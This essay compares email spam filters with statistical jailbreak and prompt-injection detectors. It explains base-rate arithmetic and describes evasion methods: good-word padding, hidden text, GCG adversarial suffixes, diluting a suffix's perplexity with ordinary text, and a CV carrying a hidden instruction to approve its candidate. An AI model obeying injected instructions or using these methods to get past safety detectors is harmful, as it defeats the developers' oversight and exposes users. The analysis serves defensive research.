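# What spam filtering teaches about statistical jailbreak detectors

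## What a spam filter and a jailbreak detector each decide

A spam filter is a program that separates unwanted email, called spam, from legitimate email, called ham, before either reaches the inbox. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), a short account of how Google filters its email, defines spam as "anything unwanted by the user". That includes advertising, phishing (forged messages that trick people out of passwords or money) and bulk newsletters. Because the definition depends on the user, the same newsletter can be spam to one subscriber but not to another. Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026).

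Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the forbidden output anyway, and a jailbreak detector is a program that tries to spot such prompts, usually before the model answers. A spam filter has to estimate whether the recipient wants a message. The user who writes a jailbreak wants the result, so the detector has to estimate instead whether the developer has forbidden it.

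Prompt injection is a related trick against applications that run on a language model. The developer writes instructions, the application joins them to text from somewhere else, and the model receives it all as one string. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. He attributes the weakness to the fact that models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data. An injection is direct when the user types the overriding instructions, and indirect when they are inside material the model reads, as in the CV example.

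People often confuse "jailbreak" with "prompt injection", which annoys Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about both. One prompt can be both, because "jailbreak" describes the attacker's goal and "injection" describes the method. For example, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attackers who inject a jailbreak to override the developer's instructions.

### From blocklists to prompt detectors

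People first fought spam by complaining to the spammer's internet provider. In *Stopping Spam*, Paul Graham (2003) considered this laborious but not useless, because although spammers expected to lose accounts and kept new ones ready, each closure did them some harm. Administrators also kept blocklists of addresses and servers known for spam, and programmers, including Graham, wrote filtering rules by hand. Graham spent about six months on his, and the early ones worked very well. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch because each tightening of the rules also caught more innocent mail.

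He then had a program count words instead. A Bayesian filter compares how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then combines the evidence into a probability that the message is spam. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) dates the first papers on the idea to a 1998 conference, but the method spread after 2002. Within a year, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported spam designed to get past Bayesian filters. Large providers kept the older methods as well. Taylor and colleagues describe a Google system that ran hand-written rules alongside machine-learned rules and a reputation score for each sender.

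Prompt detectors are much newer. From 2023 on, researchers proposed screening prompts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, to catch automated attacks that append near-gibberish to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes how these filters flag any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a fixed limit. Other detectors turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and check how close it lies to known attacks. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, took a heavier approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and trained dedicated models to screen conversations. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used a linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's own internal activations) as its first stage and a combination of classifiers as its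 second.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these programs are statistical detectors, which turn a text into a number and flag the text when the number crosses a threshold. Graham used a probability and treated mail as spam above 0.9. Other detectors may use a sum of word weights, a perplexity or a distance between embeddings. The arithmetic of errors is the same for all of them and needs three terms.

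The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. Recall is the share of attacks (or of spam) that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that a lower threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate email.

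Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reports running a Bayesian filter on 10,075 messages from his own mail, 6,658 legitimate and 3,417 spam. The filter flagged 99.80% of the spam and 0.06% of the legitimate mail. That is about 3,410 spam messages and four legitimate ones, so 99.9% of the messages it flagged were spam (its precision).

How strict a filter should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For email, Graham thought losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He added that good filters make the loss worse, because people stop checking what the filter has caught. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that many users hardly ever open the spam folder. The same ratio may not hold for prompts. A user whose harmless question is refused at least knows about it and can rephrase, while a missed jailbreak can do far more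 damage than an unwanted advertisement. Phishing is a closer comparison, and for it Taylor and colleagues suggest weighting mistakes more heavily and filtering more aggressively.

### Why rare attacks mean mostly false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 flagged prompts are attacks, so precision is under 2%.

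In general, with the base rate meaning the share of all messages that are attacks:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example only from 1.8% to 2%. To make even half of the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000. Even Graham-Cumming's excellent email filter would fall short of that target. Its precision was 99.9% when one message in three was spam, but with the same error rates it would be about 14% if only 100 messages in a million were attacks.

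Computer security faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them traces of a break-in. If a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to react to them.

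A false-positive rate of 0.5% is within the range of recent measurements for prompt detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations sampled from real Claude traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates on a set of benign prompts from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) used other prompts and found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805, or 1.83%, while the detector JBShield rejected one. The paper attributes JBShield's low rate to more permissive rules, not to a better detector. A test of this size is also too small to show whether a detector errs on as few as one harmless prompt in 11,000, because such a detector would most likely make no errors on 1,805 prompts, and so would many worse detectors.

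The figure of 100 attacks per million is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and the true rate surely differs between services. The limited evidence suggests that attacks are uncommon even where one would expect to find them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) drew on conversations from hacking events and from a site that invited users to share their wildest chats. Most conversations in a hand-checked sample were not jailbreak attempts.

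*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) counted indirect injections by searching 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases. The search matched 20,350 pages, and manual checks confirmed real injections in 9,676 of them, or about 8 per million addresses. Slightly under half of the flagged pages were genuine, a remarkably high share for such a low base rate. These exact phrases almost never occur by accident, so the search wrongly flagged only about 9 pages per million. Relying on exact phrases also lowers recall, because the search would have missed injections in unusual wording, but nobody can compute by how much. When Google ran a similar search in 2026, most of the raw matches were harmless, many of them research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

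The harm from low precision depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If it only refuses the prompt, it will refuse one harmless prompt in 200, which it may find acceptable. Low precision is a bigger problem if alarms lead to human review or to bans, which NIST lists among the possible responses to malicious users. If each prompt in the example came from a different person, banning users after a single alarm would shut out about 55 innocent people for every attacker.

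### Who writes the message and who suffers from it

A spam filter and a jailbreak detector can use the same mathematics in very different settings. The table lists their usual roles.

| | Email spam | Direct jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the message | An outsider | The user | An outsider, who plants it in a web page, document or email |
| Who or what reads it | The recipient | The model | The model, while working for the user |
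| Who is harmed | The recipient | Mostly other people, through misuse of the output | Often the user |
| Who could report it | The recipient | Hardly anyone except the provider | The user, if the user notices |

Indirect injection resembles email spam more closely than a direct jailbreak does. An outsider writes the message, which is sometimes itself an email, and the harm tends to fall on the recipient, who therefore has a reason to complain. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes instructions planted in the data that Google's assistant reads while handling a user's request, and warns that an attack may work without any input from the user. A direct jailbreak has no such victim in the conversation. The user wanted the forbidden answer and will not report it, which is a problem for any filter that learns from complaints.

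An email recipient can see a spam message and click "Report Spam", but a user may never know about an injection in a web page. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. People may also disagree about what counts as an attack, as they do about whether newsletters are spam. Around 4,000 of the injections in that study were attempts by websites to protect their data from AI systems, while some 1,500 were attempts to manipulate reputations. A site owner who tells AI systems to leave a page alone is unlikely to call that an attack, but a user whose assistant stops working might.

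Attackers also differ in what they can find out about a filter. In a passive attack, the attacker guesses what the filter will let through and gets no feedback. In an active attack, the attacker sends test messages and sees which ones get through. Spammers can't count on getting that feedback. Graham-Cumming describes one way to get it, the web bug, a remote image in an email that shows the sender when someone has opened the message, but mail programs can block it by not loading remote images. Lowd and Meek point out that an active attack needs user-level access to the filter, which a spammer may not have. A jailbreaker always has it, because the model's answer or refusal comes straight back. Someone who hides an attack in a web page usually has to guess, as a spammer does, unless the same assistant is sold to the public, in which case they can open an account and test the attack there.

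## Word-statistics filters and the padding that defeated them

A spammer who cannot test messages against a filter has to guess which words will lower a message's spam score. Most of the filters that spread after 2002 computed this score with a method called naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek list five such filters, including SpamAssassin and SpamBayes.

### Adding up the evidence word by word

From its word counts in two piles of mail, known spam and known legitimate mail, a naive Bayes filter computes the odds that a new message is spam, meaning the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is legitimate. Bayes' theorem breaks these odds into pieces that the filter can count:

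odds of spam = [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] × [P(word 1 | spam) ÷ P(word 1 | legitimate)] × [P(word 2 | spam) ÷ P(word 2 | legitimate)] × …

The first factor is the odds that a message is spam before the filter reads it, which depend only on how much of all mail is spam. Every later factor is how many times more common a word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Multiplying the factors is strictly correct only if words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. Words such as "mortgage" and "lenders" tend to appear together, and people call the method naive because it assumes independence anyway.

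Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] + w₁ + w₂ + …, where each w = log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)]

So every word has a fixed weight. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. (A word that had occurred in only one pile would get an infinite weight, so filters add a small constant to the counts.)

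Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the sum starts at zero, and the logarithms are to base 2, so each point doubles the odds that a message is spam. The filter flags anything above 3 points, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. A spammer sends a mortgage advertisement, then tries again with four extra words. The word frequencies in this example are invented.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Points |
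|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 6.4% | 0.1% | +6 |
| lenders | 1.6% | 0.1% | +4 |
| click | 32% | 4% | +3 |
| **Total for the original message** | | | **13** |
| draft | 0.1% | 1.6% | −4 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −3 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 4% | −3 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| **Total with the extra words** | | | **1** |

The original message has odds of about 8,000 to 1 of being spam, and the filter easily blocks it. Adding the extra words, which is called a good-word attack, lowers the odds to 2 to 1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact.

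The main alternative to naive Bayes in these experiments was the maximum-entropy filter, which statisticians call logistic regression. Both filters add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes uses the counts to compute each weight separately, while a maximum-entropy filter adjusts all the weights together until they predict the known labels as well as possible. If two words nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, but a maximum-entropy filter can divide it between them. This usually makes the maximum-entropy filter more accurate, but it does nothing to prevent the good-word attack, because the score is still a sum of word weights.

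### Disguised words and hidden text

In 2003 Graham wrote that spammers could get past a Bayesian filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers tried both. John Graham-Cumming, author of the free Bayesian filter POPFile, began collecting their tricks in January 2003, and in *SPUTR* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) he put the count at 55. Virus Bulletin's *Spammers' Compendium* sorts such tricks by purpose, with categories such as "bad word obfuscation" and "good word insertion".

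The crudest obfuscation was misspelling a word, as in "V1agra", or spacing out its letters. A human reader can still understand the word, but a filter that has never seen it doesn't count it as evidence of spam. Once the filter has learned the new spelling, the trick backfires, because legitimate correspondents sometimes write "Viagra" but almost never "V1agra". In Graham's filter, the correct spelling had a spam probability of 0.9848 and the misspelling 0.9998. The gap would be smaller for most people, because Graham received a lot of legitimate mail about spam. Even a lone letter S in a subject line, left over from a spaced-out word, had a spam probability of 0.9427.

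Other tricks relied on HTML, the markup language that controls how an email looks. A spammer could put an invisible comment in the middle of a word, so that the mail program displayed the whole word while a simple filter read two meaningless fragments. Or the spammer could write innocent words in white on a white background, which the filter would count but the recipient would not see. Graham-Cumming (2003) proposed a rule in *The Spammer's Compendium*: "If the user can't see it neither should the Bayes engine". POPFile removed the comments, rejoined the broken words and kept track of background colours. Graham-Cumming concluded that parsing the message was harder than the statistics.

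These tricks were common. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected from July 2003 to April 2004, and found some kind of trickery in 80% of them. White-on-white text remained popular, mainly for hiding good words. But the use of HTML comments was falling, and the share of spam with no tricks was rising. He thought some spammers had realised that the tricks made their messages easier to spot.

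Hidden padding never went away, though. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports finding it throughout a monitoring period that ended in July 2025, much more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Invisible French words in one English phishing email led Microsoft's software to misidentify the email's language. Filters that use language models are vulnerable too. In a test on another phishing email, a small piece of hidden text led GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the message's intent as positive instead of neutral. Talos recommends removing invisible text before a message reaches any detector, much as Graham-Cumming advised in 2003.

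That remedy depends on a difference between what the filter reads and what the recipient sees. It carries over well to some indirect prompt injections, since most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. It helps much less with a prompt typed into a chatbot, because the model reads the whole prompt and the detector can't discard any of it as unseen.

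### Padding with random words

Spammers also padded their messages with visible text, often words picked at random from a dictionary. Graham expected this to be "mostly a wash", because most random words would never have occurred in the user's mail and so would count as roughly neutral. In 2004, Graham-Cumming added random words to a small spam message and tested the padded versions on POPFile. Only 0.04% of them got through.

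Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a less reassuring result the same year. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, with 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. Then they took one very short spam message that both filters caught, padded it with 10 to 400 words, and repeated this 1,000 times for each length. They drew the words from a dictionary in one version of the test, and in the other from a list of common English words from which they had removed the ones typical of spam.

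CRM114 caught every padded message. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

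SpamBayes classified no message with 50 added common words as legitimate. Graham-Cumming wrote in his review of this work that 50 words were enough to get a message past the filter, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past. With 100 common words, SpamBayes classified 94% of the messages as legitimate. Training it on the original short message first reduced that rate only to about 74%, and adding 200 words still worked every time.

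Graham-Cumming also reported a more serious criticism, that the test emails had almost no header information. Headers record where a message came from and how it travelled, and Bayesian filters use them heavily. A very short message with a minimal header contains hardly any evidence of spam, so the padding has little to outweigh. This may explain part of the difference from his own result. Wittel and Wu suggested differences in the training mail or in how the filters compute scores as possible explanations, and they thought a larger test was necessary. Their experiment tested one spam message on two filters, with completely different results, so it shows that padding can work but provides little evidence of how often it would.

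### Choosing words that look legitimate

Lowd and Meek ran the larger test in 2005. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested both filters on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first week of that May. The filters used almost 290,000 features, mostly words but also header properties.

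They set both thresholds so that the false-positive rate was 10%. That is very high for an email filter, but part of it came from users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to beat. Fewer false alarms require a higher threshold, so a spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as much to get it through. Because attacks on chatbots are rare, a prompt detector needs a false-positive rate far below 5%, so attackers probably have to lower their scores by even less.

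To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 is then enough to get half of the blocked spam through. The attacker has to find words with strongly negative weights without being able to query the filter.

Adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be caught. The words' average weight was slightly positive, so 132 of them would raise a message's naive Bayes score by a full point. With the maximum-entropy filter, the same increase took 555 words. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that spam already made up most email and many spam messages contained random words, so an obscure word was more likely to come from a spammer than from a friend. One padded message in Graham-Cumming's 2003 collection, for example, includes the word "aristocratical".

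Common English words did better. Lowd and Meek tested lists of the most frequent words from four public collections of text. The words in most of these lists had negative weights on average, but the weights were so small that an attacker would usually have to add more than 1,000 words to each message.

The third method was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. For each word, Lowd and Meek divided its frequency in one of the four collections by its frequency in a public archive of recent spam, and kept the words with the highest ratios. This is very close to how naive Bayes computes its weights, so the attacker is in effect building a rough copy of the filter from public data. The table gives the estimated number of words needed to get the median blocked spam message past the filter.

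| Source of ordinary English | Common words: naive Bayes | Common words: maximum entropy | High-ratio words: naive Bayes | High-ratio words: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. That is about the length of a paragraph, and the attacker could compile either list without access to Hotmail. But the best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who didn't know which kind of filter the target used could not count on either number.

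The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but not clearly safer. At the same false-positive rate it missed 31% less spam, but its weights were more extreme. Its most negative feature had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so that one feature could provide almost two thirds of the score change needed to disguise a typical spam message. Guessing is unlikely to turn up the best words, but an attacker who can send test messages can find them and needs far fewer words.

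Graham's answer to all this in 2002, which Graham-Cumming quotes, was that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are things like friends' names and work jargon, which spammers have no way of knowing. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, suggested building this into the filter. It would give weight to a word only to the extent that a stranger could not guess that the user uses it, and would treat easily guessed words as nearly neutral.

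This is a good defence for a filter that learns from one person's mail. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on mail from many Hotmail users, because each user had labelled too few messages to train a separate filter. Words that are innocent across a whole population are much easier to guess. Wittel and Wu likewise considered one filter shared across an organisation an easier target than many individual filters. A company that runs the same jailbreak detector for all its customers has the same weakness, and it can't rely on private vocabulary unless it fits a separate detector to each customer.

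### From word lists to plausible text

A hundred unrelated words at the bottom of an email look odd, so a filter might search for them. Graham suggested in 2003 that filters could estimate whether text was grammatical and ignore it if it wasn't. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues report in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* that algorithms for detecting blocks of added words existed by 2007.

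Lowd and Meek did not expect this to last. An attacker could search the internet for paragraphs containing many good words, or use a language model to turn a word list into sentences. The first method was already practical, but the language models of 2005 were so weak that the second was mostly a future possibility. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes an experiment by Webb and colleagues, who combined spam with passages from legitimate emails. Four filters that had been up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail fell to between 50% and 75% on these mixtures. Checking the grammar would not have helped, because people had written the padding as ordinary correspondence.

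Spammers could also follow Graham's other route and use fewer bad words. He thought rewriting a message in less suspicious language was the only approach of this kind likely to succeed, but that spammers would have to do it by hand because automating it "would take AI." Karlberger and colleagues automated a simple version by replacing suspicious words with synonyms. They tested it on 100 spam messages stripped of all headers except the subject line. The filter DSPAM missed 25 of the original messages and 56 at the most effective substitution setting. SpamAssassin's misses rose only from 25 to 32, and Gmail's from 15 to 23.

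Language models made rewriting spam much easier. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught, at a cost of about 0.17 cents per message. SpamAssassin passed 73.7% of the reworded messages when they had only minimal headers, but 9.4% when they kept their original headers. Replacing individual words using a prepared list got at most 0.4% through.

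The 73.7% figure comes from only 137 messages, because SpamAssassin missed 91% of the collection once most of the headers were removed, even before any rewording. The emails were also almost 20 years old. The gap between the two results is more informative than either number, since the language model changed only the body of each email and the original headers were usually enough to identify it as spam. Wittel and Wu's critics had made the same point about headers two decades earlier.

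Spammers have adopted the technique. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reports on a study and quotes the study's lead author, Wei Hao, who found that attackers used AI mainly to evade spam filters and reduce errors in their writing.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

If good words in one part of a message can cancel bad words in another, a filter might do better to judge the parts separately. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this in 2008. Their filter splits each email into parts, estimates a spam probability p for each part, and combines them like this:

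P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The result is never lower than the probability of the most suspicious part. If three parts have probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.01, the whole message gets about 0.965. Lowering the third part's probability to 0 changes this by less than 0.001. In the mortgage example, by contrast, every added word lowered the total.

They compared four ways of splitting a message. The simplest, split-half, cuts it in the middle, on the theory that spammers put their padding at one end to keep the advertisement readable. Split-term sorts the words, regardless of position, into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. Split-projection and split-subtraction both compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, and derive one part from each comparison.

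Jorgensen and colleagues split 36,674 emails chronologically into 11 batches. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next, newer one. In the main experiment, they left the training mail unpadded and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test mail. They kept precision at 0.9 and measured recall. The last three filters in the table classify each message as a whole.

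| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression (maximum entropy) | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam had padding, so a filter that caught all of the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam would have a recall of 0.5. Naive Bayes ended up with that recall, so the padding seems to have worked nearly every time. The attack succeeded even though most of the padding had no effect on the score, since only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used.

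Split-term held up far better under attack than the other filters, but without an attack it missed 3.7% of spam, against 1.4% for logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, using logistic regression to score only suspicious words and ignore legitimate ones. Padding then had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.723. Legitimate words help the filter recognise legitimate mail, so without them it can't catch as much spam at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

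Split-half failed because, with enough padding, good words outweigh bad ones in both halves. Spreading the 500 words throughout the message instead of putting them at the end reduced its recall further, from 0.673 to 0.506. This made no difference to the other methods because they do not depend on position.

In an extreme test, the attacker knew the training mail and the chosen features exactly, and added every useful good word to every spam message. Split-term's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772, while the three ordinary filters caught less than 6% of the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters, even split-term, defeated for practical purposes, though they thought no real spammer would know so much. Split-term sorts words one by one, so it should cope with padding made of fluent sentences. But it needs some suspicious words to put in the suspicious group,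 and a message that a language model has reworded may contain almost none.

### Why more text can offset a bad score

The good-word attack does not depend on anything peculiar to email. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the words in a text and flags it when the total S exceeds a threshold T. If an attacker can add words with an average weight of −a, the number needed to escape is

n = (S − T) ÷ a

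For the median blocked spam message at Hotmail, S − T was 1 by definition, and the best passive word list against naive Bayes had an a of about 0.009, which gives the figure of 112 words. A more suspicious message needs more padding, but without a length limit, some amount is always enough. Better training can make S larger or a smaller, but the attack still works if the attacker has a supply of words with negative weights and enough room to add them.

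Padding can also fool filters whose features aren't words. Jorgensen and colleagues attacked a filter that compresses each email twice, once with a model of spam and once with a model of legitimate mail, and chooses the class whose model gives the shorter result. The length of a compressed text is a sum over its characters, so adding good words shifts this score too. By default, the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, so it missed much of the padding at the end. When they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, the filter read more of the padding and its recall under attack fell to 0.627.

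An email filter can keep padding from defeating it by limiting how much the text counts. In the version of SpamAssassin that Karlberger and colleagues tested, the word statistics could contribute between −2.6 and 3.5 points, and the filter flagged a message at 5 points. A link to a known spam site could add more than 10, so even perfect padding would leave the message above 7. This is largely why replacing words with synonyms worked so much better on DSPAM, which relied more on the words alone. The spammer needs the link to make money and can't offset its points by writing more text. A jailbreak detector that reads only the prompt has no such separate evidence, because the attacker wrote everything it scores.

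## Perplexity detectors and the prompts they miss

Perplexity detectors do for prompts roughly what Graham's proposed grammar check would have done for email.

Researchers proposed perplexity detectors in response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a suffix to a forbidden request and keeps changing the suffix's tokens to make the model more likely to comply. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments and symbols that no person would write. Suffixes found using freely downloadable models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

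### From token probabilities to a score

A language model works through a text from left to right and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a prompt, the detector splits it into tokens and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then combines these probabilities:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) ÷ t]

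Here t is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. The detector flags the prompt if its perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold.

If a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/5, their product is 1/400, and the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. The text is about as hard for the model to predict as if every token were chosen from four or five equally likely options. Replacing the third token with one that has a probability of 1/100,000 raises the perplexity to about 45, if the other probabilities stay the same.

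A perplexity detector needs only a threshold and a language model, which can be small and old. Unlike a Bayesian spam filter, it doesn't have to learn from labelled examples of attacks.

### The first test, on machine-made suffixes

The idea goes back to *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023), which scored prompts with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG for 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one graphics processor, and collected 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% of these had a perplexity above 1,000.

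Some prompts scored below 18 because they still had the program's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks. After several exclamation marks, another one is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because the starting suffix has no effect on a model. All the remaining attacks scored above 200.

They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Prompts in proper English mostly had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and the unusual ones often contained foreign words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or odd symbols. A simple perplexity threshold would therefore block many harmless prompts.

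Length helped distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts, because a GCG prompt contains a complete request plus a long suffix and is never just a word or two. Alon and Kamfonas trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens. They measured success with the F2 score, which combines precision and recall and weights a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm.

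| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

LightGBM caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. Its F2 scores imply about one false positive on roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, which would be good enough even for a service where only 100 prompts in a million are attacks. But the ordinary test prompts came from the same seven collections as the training prompts, and two thirds of all of them came from a single collection. Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to what people type into chatbots, and the false-positive rate on such data could be much higher.

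The test set also contained 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand. LightGBM missed all of them.

### How ordinary text hides a short attack

GCG prompts are easy to catch partly because the suffix makes up so much of the text. The same suffix in a long prompt would be harder to see. Suppose 25 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 are in a prompt with 475 other tokens, which have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity averages the logarithms, so for the whole prompt

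log perplexity = (25 × log 5,000 + 475 × log 20) ÷ 500 = (25 × 8.517 + 475 × 2.996) ÷ 500 ≈ 3.27

and the perplexity is about 26. Without the attack it would be 20. A threshold low enough to catch this prompt would also flag a great many harmless ones.

Padding a jailbreak prompt with ordinary text looks like the good-word attack on email, but it is easier to carry out. A spammer has to find words with negative weights, and random dictionary words can even raise the spam score. Perplexity is an average, so any ordinary text lowers it. Padding can't bring the score below the perplexity of the padding itself, but that hardly helps the defender, since the padding scores the same as a harmless prompt.

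The obvious remedy is to compute perplexity over short stretches of text, called windows, and flag the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. In the example, a 10-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000 no matter how much text surrounds it. Jorgensen and colleagues split emails into parts for the same reason, but half an email still has plenty of room for padding, while a 10-token window has almost none.

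Checking a prompt in windows increases the chance of a false alarm. If one in 1,000 windows of ordinary text exceeded the threshold, and windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 50 windows would have about a 5% chance of being flagged. To keep the false-positive rate down, the provider has to raise the threshold, which lets attackers use higher-perplexity text without being flagged.

### Attackers who know about the filter

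Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five open models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so none would trigger the filter without a suffix. The windowed filter, with 10-token windows, caught every GCG attack. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others.

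Jain and colleagues then changed the attack program so that it also tried to keep perplexity low. The new suffixes nearly always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. Even those helped the attacker little, because they worked about as well as no suffix at all. The program couldn't find text that was both fluent and effective, though they noted that better programs might.

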